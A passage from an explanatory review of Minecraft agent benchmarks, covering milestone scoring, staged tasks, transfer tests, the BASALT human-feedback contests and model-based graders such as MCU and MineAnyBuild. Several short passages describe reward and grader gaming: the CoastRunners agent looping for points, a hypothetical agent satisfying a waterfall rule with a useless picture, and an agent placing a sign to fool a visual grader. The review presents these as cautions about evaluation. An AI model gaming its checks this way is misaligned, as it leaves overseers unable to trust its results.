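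The score also depends on the points chosen for each milestone. The crafting run earns 87% of the maximum on the scale above, but the same tools would earn 35% on MineRL's much steeper scale. Yi and colleagues therefore also report the percentage of runs that reach each milestone, which does not depend on the points.

The ranking of real models can also depend on whether they are scored by milestones or by completed tasks. In MineExplorer, GPT-5.4 reached a larger share of milestones than GPT-5.2 (42.9% versus 41.6%) but completed fewer tasks (18.1% versus 21.3%).

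Even a share can be hard to interpret, because it depends on what the denominator includes. Song and colleagues report that the agent STEVE-1 passed 8.4% of all planned stages but reached 25.5% of item milestones. The second figure counts only items connected to stages the agent attempted, so an agent that stops early is not penalized for missing items from later stages.

### How a chain hides its later stages

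If a task has eleven stages and an agent passes each one 90% of the time, it completes the whole task in

0.9¹¹ ≈ 31%

of runs. It gets as far as attempting the last stage in only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Now compare a second agent that is just as good at the first ten stages but half as good at the last. It finishes about 16% of runs. With twenty runs each, the expected result is six successes against three, a difference that chance could easily produce or reverse. Most of the runs contain no information about the stage where the agents differ.

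The runs that reach a late stage are also unusual. They may have had easier terrain, and those that took longer to get there have less time left. Yi and colleagues reduce the second problem by estimating how often an agent reaches the next milestone within 40,000 ticks (about 33 minutes) of the previous one. They note that the estimate is too high if agents that arrive late also tend to search more slowly.

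A more direct remedy is to start each stage separately with the necessary equipment, as Yi and colleagues did in EviCraft and Xie and colleagues did in LiveCraft. However, separate stages don't test whether an agent prepares for what comes next. The experimenter decides how much food it carries, where it starts and what it should do, and a bad decision in one stage has no effect on another. Xie and colleagues therefore added a continuous run with 76 checkpoints derived from the stages. With basic tools and a paused world, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved five of the eight separate stages but passed only 45 of the 76 checkpoints in the continuous run.

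A stage tested on its own can also be harder than the same step in a full run. In EviCraft, under the line-of-sight rule, DeepSeek's model made an iron pickaxe in half of its attempts at the separate stage and in 92% of full runs. The separate stage allowed ten minutes and ended at the first death, which accounted for nine of the fifteen failures. In a full run, the agent had up to an hour and could respawn.

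### Seeds, repeats and matched worlds

A single success, such as the dragon run, is weak evidence of reliability, because even a method that works one time in twenty sometimes succeeds on the first try.

Repeating a run in one world, as in the OpenKAGE study, shows only how much scores vary because of the agent's own randomness. Using several worlds tests whether the result holds in other worlds, but differences in terrain make the scores noisier. EviCraft uses ten worlds with five runs in each, so it can measure both the variation between runs in the same world and the variation between worlds.

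Those fifty runs do not amount to fifty independent tests. If one world has a diamond near the starting point, all five runs there benefit. This is why Yi and colleagues compare the two information rules world by world:

difference = (1/W) × sum over worlds of (mean score with loaded chunks − mean score with line of sight)

W is the number of worlds. The 95% interval is the middle 95% of 10,000 differences, each calculated from ten worlds drawn at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed.

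They also use a test that can be done by hand. If the rule made no difference, each world would be equally likely to favour either side, so ten worlds could produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of plus and minus signs. When all ten worlds favour loaded chunks, only the all-plus and all-minus patterns give a difference that large, so the probability is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With five worlds, the probability could never fall below 2/32, or about 0.06, so this test could not reach the usual 5% threshold however consistent the results were.

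### Budgets and game settings

Two agents with equal budgets by one measure can have unequal budgets by another. Yi and colleagues measure budgets in game ticks, while Xie and colleagues use real time, so a slow model gets fewer actions in LiveCraft. Song and colleagues give agents the same number of game steps, but some of their agents still made 1.5 times as many planning calls as others, because an agent that passes more stages has more to plan.

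Yi and colleagues do not tell the agent its time limit, so they can cut a two-hour recording after one hour and treat the first half as a one-hour run. An agent that knew it had two hours might have spent the first hour differently.

The penalty for dying varies even more. In EviCraft, death ends a separate stage. In LiveCraft, it sends the player back to the starting point without reducing the score, and a run ends only after 50 deaths (200 in the ten-hour task). OpenKAGE's agents kept their belongings when they died, but they played on Hard, while the agents in EviCraft and in the dragon run played on Easy. MC-EvoBench's tests of learning take place in daylight with no monsters. Results should be reported with these settings, because a reckless agent can do well under one set of rules and badly under another.

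### What the model has already read

When a language model makes a stone pickaxe, it may be recalling a recipe from its training text instead of working it out. Yi and colleagues allow an agent to know recipes and the usual depth of diamonds, but nothing about where things are in the test worlds, which is a practical rule for a test of search.

Ju and colleagues tried to remove tasks that depend on such knowledge. They took 3,382 tasks from the earlier benchmark MCU and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether someone who had never played could complete each one with common sense. They kept 1,497 tasks, including chopping trees, smelting iron and trading with villagers, and removed others such as crafting a piston, enchanting a sword and building a Nether portal.

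The filter is lenient enough to keep "mine diamond ore" on the grounds that people would expect to dig deeper for rarer materials, though they couldn't infer from common sense that the ore yields nothing without an iron pickaxe. One of the finished tasks asks the agent to collect coal and trade with an armourer for a helmet. In the ordinary game, armourers pay emeralds for coal and charge emeralds for helmets, which a newcomer would have to discover. The filter reduces but does not eliminate the advantage of having read the guides. A stricter test would change the recipes so that remembered ones no longer worked.

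A group of language models built scenes from the remaining tasks, each chaining one to four steps. The instruction describes the final goal and leaves the agent to work out the prerequisites. People then checked all 1,039 scenes and rejected 226, including about a third of the four-step ones, for problems such as a faulty scene or a rule that did not match its step.

Eighteen models played the 813 remaining tasks from screenshots, with three minutes of game time for each:

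| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps | Milestones reached in four-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 32.7% | 20.7% | 12.3% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 28.7% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 10.2% | 8.3% | 2.6% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 0% | 23.5% |

Independent failures at each step do not explain the drop. If Claude Opus 4.6 passed every step 77.7% of the time, it would complete 60% of two-step tasks and 36% of four-step ones. The time limit probably doesn't explain the drop either, since the multi-step tasks the model completed took an average of 107 of the 1,800 steps allowed.

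Hidden prerequisites may explain some of the failures, but Ju and colleagues' review found that navigation was the most common problem and that misunderstanding the goal accounted for only about 10%. The results therefore show that these agents rarely completed several connected steps from screenshots, but they don't establish that the cause was an inability to infer missing steps.

Claude Opus 4.6's lead also deserves some caution, because the same model filtered the tasks and built the scenes, and the people checking them watched recordings of it playing. Ju and colleagues argue that human checks and fixed rules limit any bias, but the checkers may still have found it easier to approve a scene that this model had completed.

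### Testing whether experience helps

MC-EvoBench tests whether an agent gets better at Minecraft by playing it. An agent that has played for an hour may do better in the next because it learned something, or because it still has its pickaxe. To separate these explanations, Song and colleagues let the agent practise on source tasks, then reset the world and empty the agent's inventory before a different target task. The agent can carry over only a file it wrote during practice, which the evaluator freezes before the target task starts.

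In the tests they ran, the file contained up to 256 text records. Each describes a task, the plan, the instructions the agent carried out and how it ended. The agent was a version of JARVIS-1, in which a language model plans and STEVE-1 operates the keyboard and mouse. When it gets a new task, it looks up as many as four records with the highest

match = (words the two task instructions share ÷ all the different words in both) + 0.15 if the recorded attempt succeeded

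and gives them to the planner.

Each target task has four versions. In the first, the agent has had no practice. In the second, it has practised a related task, such as collecting birch logs and making planks before a target that requires the same with acacia. In the third, it has practised unrelated collecting tasks for the same number of game steps. In the fourth, it has practised the related tasks in reverse order. If related practice helps, the agent should do best in the second version.

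The table gives the average share of stages passed, over five runs per condition in a single world:

| Target | Stages | No practice | Related | Unrelated | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acacia logs and planks | 2 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Wooden shovel, after practising an axe | 5 | 32% | 20% | 16% | 24% |
| Stone shovel, after practising a stone pickaxe | 8 | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

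Related practice did not beat having no practice on any target, and on the two shovels it did worse. Song and colleagues also compare it with the average of the two other kinds of practice:

adjusted gain = related − ½ × (unrelated + reversed)

The adjusted gain for acacia is +5 percentage points (95% interval −72 to +82), but it comes entirely from one run, and without that run it is −19 points. The adjusted gain for the other two targets is zero, and their intervals also include zero.

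The reversed condition shows how noisy these results are. In reversed practice, the agent has to make planks before it has collected any wood, and it ran out of time on every attempt. Yet this condition had the best average on the acacia task. It's hard to see what the agent could have learned from the practice, so luck is the most likely explanation.

Song and colleagues conclude that their method produced no stable transfer, and add that another agent or a larger practice budget might produce it. The data support no stronger conclusion, because an interval from −72 to +82 points is compatible with practice being very helpful or very harmful.

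The stone-shovel results are even less informative. A run stops at the first stage it fails, and without practice, four of the five runs passed only the first of the eight stages, collecting a log. The fifth also made planks. Because none of these runs got as far as stone, the task tested wood collection instead of whether experience with stone tools carries over.

Agents also failed early in the direct tests, which have no practice phase and cover twelve main chains of tasks, from ore mining to combat. STEVE-1 and the versions of JARVIS-1 and Optimus-1 without a planner passed 7.5% to 8.4% of the stages. Of 42 attempts that included collecting wood, each of the three reached planks in 20 to 23, sticks in at most 14, and the crafting table in at most two. We therefore know almost nothing about whether they could smelt iron or fight a zombie after making the necessary tools.

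Part of the difficulty comes from the time limits. The acacia and shovel tests allow at most 450 steps per stage, or 22.5 seconds at normal speed, and breaking one log by hand takes three seconds. The limit is tight but not unreasonable, since OpenAI's paid players took a median of 50 seconds to make a crafting table, a task that covers several stages.

Adding a planner lowered the agents' scores. JARVIS-1 fell to between 1.5% and 2.8% of stages, and Optimus-1 fell to between 3.4% and 4.9%. An agent that does nothing scores 1.5%. The software that connects the planner to the controller may be part of the cause. In Optimus-1, this software deletes any planned step that contains the word "open" or "place", so an instruction to place a crafting table never reaches the controller. In both agents, it moves on to the next planned step after six seconds, whether or not the agent has finished.

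The transfer tests used this weak combination of planner and controller, so even useful notes were unlikely to improve the score. In EviCraft, the three mid-sized models, which worked through text and ready-made tools, made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of runs even under the line-of-sight rule. An agent that reliable would reach the stone stages, where practice with a stone pickaxe could affect the result.

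## Judging tasks that have no exact success test

A verifier can check whether a diamond is in the inventory, but much of what people do in Minecraft has no such test. In one task from BASALT, a contest that ran in 2021 and 2022, the agent starts in the mountains with a bucket of water and has to make a beautiful waterfall, move to a good viewpoint and take a scenic picture. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's last view before it ends the episode counts as the picture.

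Suppose an experimenter gives the agent one point if it has emptied its bucket, the water falls at least five blocks, and water is on the screen when the episode ends. An agent could earn the point by emptying the bucket over the nearest ledge and standing with its face in the water, which would make the photograph plain blue. If the experimenter then requires the agent to stand ten blocks away, it might take the picture at night, or with most of the waterfall behind a tree. Each new condition rules out one kind of bad picture, but none measures whether the picture is scenic.

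### What the contests were for

In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed the contest to encourage ways of training agents when the designer can't write the goal down. They cite an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points and circled forever collecting bonuses, never finishing the race. They argue that a learning program treats the reward rule as the complete definition of what the designer wants, when it is only evidence of it.

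One reason for choosing Minecraft was that the design of simpler games reveals their goals. In many Atari games, a player who does the wrong thing gets stuck or dies, so even agents that receive no reward and only seek novelty tend to score well. Nothing in Minecraft similarly pushes a player towards a goal such as building a waterfall.

The contest page by AIcrowd (2021) uses the waterfall to explain three kinds of human feedback. Demonstrations are a good start, but players spend most of each recording walking around the mountains and little time pouring water. The organisers' own agent, which only imitated the recordings, did not seem to have learned that it should make a waterfall. With comparisons, a person watches two of the agent's attempts and picks the better one. With corrections, a person finds a moment when the agent was in a good spot and tells it that it should have made the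 waterfall there.

### Four tasks and few rules

The organisers described each task in a short English text, which both the entrants and the judges read. The time limits below are from 2022.

| Task | Start | Goal | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | plains | enter a natural cave without digging down to it | 3 minutes |
| Make a waterfall | mountains, with water and tools | build a waterfall and photograph it | 5 minutes |
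| Build an animal pen | village, with fences, gates and animal food | pen at least two animals of one kind beside a house | 5 minutes |
| Build a house | village, with building materials | add a house in the village's style, then show it from all sides | 12 minutes |

In both village tasks, the agent must not harm the village, for example by taking animals from an existing pen. A verifier could count the animals in the new pen, but it would be hard to write one that checks whether a house matches its neighbours.

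Unlike the diamond contest, BASALT allowed any method, including hand-written behaviour, because the judges would see whether it worked. Agents could not use hidden game data, such as a list of the blocks around them. Entrants could use at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback to train for all four tasks combined, and the organisers retrained the leading entries to check them. In 2022 the organisers also supplied OpenAI's Video PreTraining agent, which could already navigate the game world, as a starting point.

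### From pairs of videos to a rating

The judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and picked the better attempt or declared a draw. The organisers turned these judgments into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for competitive games that estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. Beating a strong opponent raises the estimate more than beating a weak one, and the uncertainty shrinks as results accumulate.

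The organisers then put the four tasks on a common scale:

score = (x − μ) ÷ max(σ, 1)

Here x is the agent's rating on a task, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on that task. The final score is the average over the four tasks. Dividing by σ stops one task from dominating the result. The divisor is at least 1 because, when all the agents perform about equally on a task, dividing by a tiny σ would magnify chance differences. In 2021, for example, every entry scored between −0.12 and 0.18 on the house task.

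These scores compare only agents in the same pool. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) warns that scores from different years are not comparable. An agent can also rank first while usually failing the task, if the others do even worse.

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that judges called 80% of the pairs draws in 2021 and between 28% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also replaced a small group of contractors with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which may explain part of the drop. The workers had to pass a quiz on Minecraft and justify every choice in writing. The organisers used these justifications to find and remove 417 poor answers, leaving 3,049.

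### Winning methods and the gap to human players

The top three teams of 2021 scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the fourth scored 0.05. Shah and colleagues say a second round of judging could plausibly have reordered the top three. The winner, KAIROS, wrote the sequence of steps for each task by hand. It used a network trained on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise caves, animals and other features, and learned navigation from the demonstrations. The second team, obsidian, learned entirely by imitation. Its network had a memory, which helped the agent stay near its waterfall and end the episode there.

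The third team, NotYourRL, planned to learn from comparisons but had no time to collect them from people. It generated them automatically by assuming that human play is better than the agent's, that the agent's is better than random play, and that later clips are better than earlier ones. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons, and the model picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time. But agents trained with it did not visibly improve, so the team left the reward model out of its entry.

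In 2022 the organisers added two human experts to the pool:

| Task | Human 2 | Human 1 | GoUp | UniTeam | voggite | Imitation baseline | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
| Waterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
| Animal pen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
| House | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | −1.16 |
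| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −1.35 |

GoUp combined trained image detectors with scripts, including fixed routines for building pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the moment most like its current situation and copied what the player did next. The third team, voggite, refined the imitation baseline and added hand-written triggers, including one that made its agent start climbing down to take the picture after pouring the water.

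GoUp scored 1.05 points above the baseline and 1.44 points below the weaker human. Its largest gap was on the animal pen. Two teams, KAIROS and KABasalt, built their methods around human comparisons. They averaged −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below the baseline. The contests therefore provide little evidence that comparisons can teach an agent a goal that nobody can write down. In both years' winning entries, programmers had written much of the goal into the code.

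### The BEDD dataset

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) turned the contest's material into a lasting benchmark. It contains 13,928 recordings of people attempting the four tasks, totalling 361 hours of screen images with the matching key presses and mouse movements. It also contains the 3,049 judgements from 2022, with the judges' reasons and their answers to more specific questions, such as which player seemed more human. The judgements cover 17 players: thirteen contest entries, the imitation baseline, the random agent and two of the paper's authors.

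Researchers can compare a new agent with the stored recordings instead of repeating the whole contest, but they still need people to watch the new pairs. The original judgements took 273 hours of work, or more than five minutes each.

Milani and colleagues also suggest easily computed signals for monitoring training, such as counting right-clicks to estimate how many blocks an agent has placed. They warn against using these signals as training targets because agents can easily exploit them, for example by right-clicking without placing anything. The dataset's 95% success rate for its human recordings has a similar weakness. It counts an attempt as successful whenever the player ended it deliberately, even if the waterfall they built was ugly.

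### Automatic grading in Minecraft Universe

Minecraft Universe, or *MCU*, replaces the human judges with a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. Its 2025 version has 3,452 "atomic" tasks, each with a single goal, such as mining stone or decorating a cave. The team took them from earlier benchmarks, the Minecraft Wiki, the game's own lists of items, and brainstorming with players and language models. Experimenters can make harder tasks by removing the starting tools or by joining goals with "and" or "or". The software joins goals at random, which gives odd results such as "find melon AND mine lodestone".

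OpenAI's GPT-4o sets up each task by writing game commands. For a villager trade, it gives the agent emeralds and places the right villager nearby. It then checks its own commands, and the simulator runs them to catch errors. Tasks also have harder versions with distractions. GROOT, an agent that imitates a reference video, scored 0.85 at sleeping in a bed when the bed was in front of it on an open plain. It scored 0.50 in a furnished house, where it sometimes opened a chest or walked out instead.

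To grade a recording, GPT-4o first writes criteria for the task. For a house, it might look for four walls, a roof and a door. It then receives one frame in thirty, or one for every 1.5 seconds of play. It lists its evidence and gives a mark from 0 to 1 for each of six qualities: task progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, correction of mistakes, and creativity. For a combined task, the instructions specify:

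score for "A and B, or C" = max[(A + B) ÷ 2, C]

An agent that completes A and ignores B and C therefore gets 0.5, where a pass-or-fail test would give it nothing.

### What 91.5% agreement means

The MCU team reports that its grader agrees with people 91.5% of the time. This does not mean that GPT-4o correctly decides whether an agent succeeded in nine cases out of ten. Twenty experienced players compared pairs of recordings and could choose either one, a tie, or "both are bad". The team kept only the 236 pairs with a clear winner, then checked whether GPT-4o had given that recording the higher mark. It measured this with F1, which combines how many of the grader's picks are right with how many of the true winners it finds. The 91.5 is the average for the six qualities:

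(84 + 96 + 86 + 100 + 92 + 91) ÷ 6 = 91.5

The figure of 84 is for task progress, the quality closest to success. It is the average of 100 for survival, 100 for exploration, 85 for building, 73 for mining and 62 for crafting. Two smaller models with public weights judged crafting better than GPT-4o did. Leaving out ties also made the test easier. On every task in 2022, BASALT's judges called more than a quarter of the pairs draws, and a grader that ranks real agents will have to handle many such pairs.

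A second test gives better evidence for the grader. People and GPT-4o each marked 227 single recordings, and GPT-4o's marks correlated with people's almost as strongly as two people's marks did with each other. For task progress, the correlation was 0.78 between GPT-4o and people, and 0.83 between two people. For creativity, the figures were 0.63 and 0.69. However, marks can correlate well even if one grader is always too generous.

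### How a grader can go wrong

Sampling one frame in thirty can miss a decisive moment. Emptying a bucket takes a single tick, so the grader may see a waterfall without seeing who made it. Crafting is also hard to judge because the evidence is often a small icon in a window that is open for a few seconds.

An example in the MCU paper shows how ambiguous the results can be. According to GPT-4o's evaluation, an agent stacked two snow blocks and a carved pumpkin, but no snow golem appeared. The agent received partial credit. In Minecraft, this stack becomes a golem if the pumpkin is placed last, so either the agent used the wrong order or GPT-4o misread the recording. A verifier that checked for a golem would at least have determined whether the task succeeded.

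The grader's mistakes matter more if researchers train agents on its scores, which MCU's software allows. An agent can learn to exploit those mistakes, just as it could exploit the waterfall rule by photographing a natural waterfall. NotYourRL also found that a model can predict preferences fairly well and still not help in training. MCU instructs GPT-4o to ignore text in the video, which might otherwise influence its grading. That instruction may not be enough if an agent can type and places a sign saying it has finished.

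Tests outside Minecraft have found similar weaknesses. *VIABLE* (2026) found that vision-language models judging AI assistance for visually impaired people had trouble identifying exactly what had gone wrong, showed systematic biases, and were vulnerable to deliberately altered inputs. *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* (2026) found that models judging how well people perform physical actions relied too much on prior knowledge and were too sensitive to the wording of the question. Neither study measures the error rate in Minecraft, but both are good reasons to keep checking a sample of grades against human judgements.

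### Building from instructions in MineAnyBuild

Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MineAnyBuild*, tested whether models can design buildings. The model receives an instruction, a list of materials and, in some tasks, a reference picture. It replies with a three-dimensional grid of numbers in which each number stands for a kind of block and −1 means air. A small wooden hut with a doorway looks like this, one layer at a time from the ground up:

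```
[[1,1,1],[1,1,1],[1,1,1]]
[[1,-1,1],[1,-1,1],[1,1,1]]
[[1,-1,1],[1,-1,1],[1,1,1]]
[[1,1,1],[1,1,1],[1,1,1]]
```

Mineflayer puts the blocks in place, and GPT-4.1 grades pictures of the result on a scale of 1 to 10. When the tested model plans a building from a description, completeness counts for 40% of the grade, complexity for 30% and appearance for 30%. The grader also sees a human-made version, which counts as an 8. In the creative tasks, creativity makes up 80% of the grade. A grid that Mineflayer can't build scores zero.

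The benchmark has about 4,000 tasks, but two of its five categories consist of questions about pictures and involve no building. In one, the model decides whether two shapes are the same after rotation. The other tests spatial common sense, such as whether furniture is in a sensible place.

| Model | Planned building | Exact positions given | Creative building | Rotation questions | Common sense | Overall (of 100) |
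|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.27 | 4.75 | 2.73 | 24.4% | 7.32 | 41.02 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.48 | 5.07 | 3.10 | 17.6% | 6.94 | 40.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.53 | 4.80 | 2.73 | 16.9% | 7.52 | 40.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.29 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 16.0% | 6.30 | 23.30 |

GPT-4o had the highest overall score, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the three building categories, averaging 3.88 to GPT-4o's 3.58. The common-sense category has only 50 questions, yet it accounted for more than a third of GPT-4o's total because all five categories count equally. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can build.

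Wei and colleagues found that models often described a sensible design but could not turn it into a correct grid, and that they fell back on plain boxes when a task became complicated. To check GPT-4.1's grading, they had people mark 50 results, and the rank correlation between the two sets of marks was 0.76. When GPT-4.1 graded the same buildings ten times, most marks stayed within about one point of the average. Its grading is therefore consistent, but it could still judge designs poorly. Human grading is also limited, because most volunteers grew tired when the number of designs rose from 10 to 30.

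Some building tasks do not need a grader because a program can check the result. *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 723 such tasks, each based on a construction instruction written by experts. This works when an instruction is precise enough to check, but "build a beautiful waterfall" is too vague.

### What judges and agents can see

Judges often see different images from the agents they are judging. In the 2021 BASALT contest, judges watched video at normal resolution, while the agents usually received a much smaller image. The organisers made the smaller image by shrinking the full-size one, so its pixels differed slightly from those in the small images used for training. AIcrowd warned that this difference, though invisible to people, might make a neural network play worse.

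BASALT's judges could see only what the agent looked at. The house task therefore ends with a tour, since judges can assess little of a house that the agent doesn't show them. An agent might also damage a neighbouring house off camera. A verifier with access to the world's blocks could detect that damage, so using both judges and a verifier would be better than using either alone.

In MineAnyBuild, the model writes the whole grid in one attempt without seeing the building. Only the grader receives the pictures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet built the five Olympic rings wrongly overlapping instead of flat in one plane. A human builder would probably notice this by stepping back, and could then fix it. An agent that used Mineflayer step by step could read back the position of every block, but it would still have to work out from the coordinates how the building looked.

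The pictures can also misrepresent the building. The first viewer that Wei and colleagues tried could not draw stairs or slabs, which many Minecraft roofs are made of. A grader using it would have marked models down for leaving out roofs they had built. The team switched to a slower recording tool that draws every block but requires manual work. Sending those pictures back to the model and letting it revise its design would show how much of its low score comes from not seeing what it builds.
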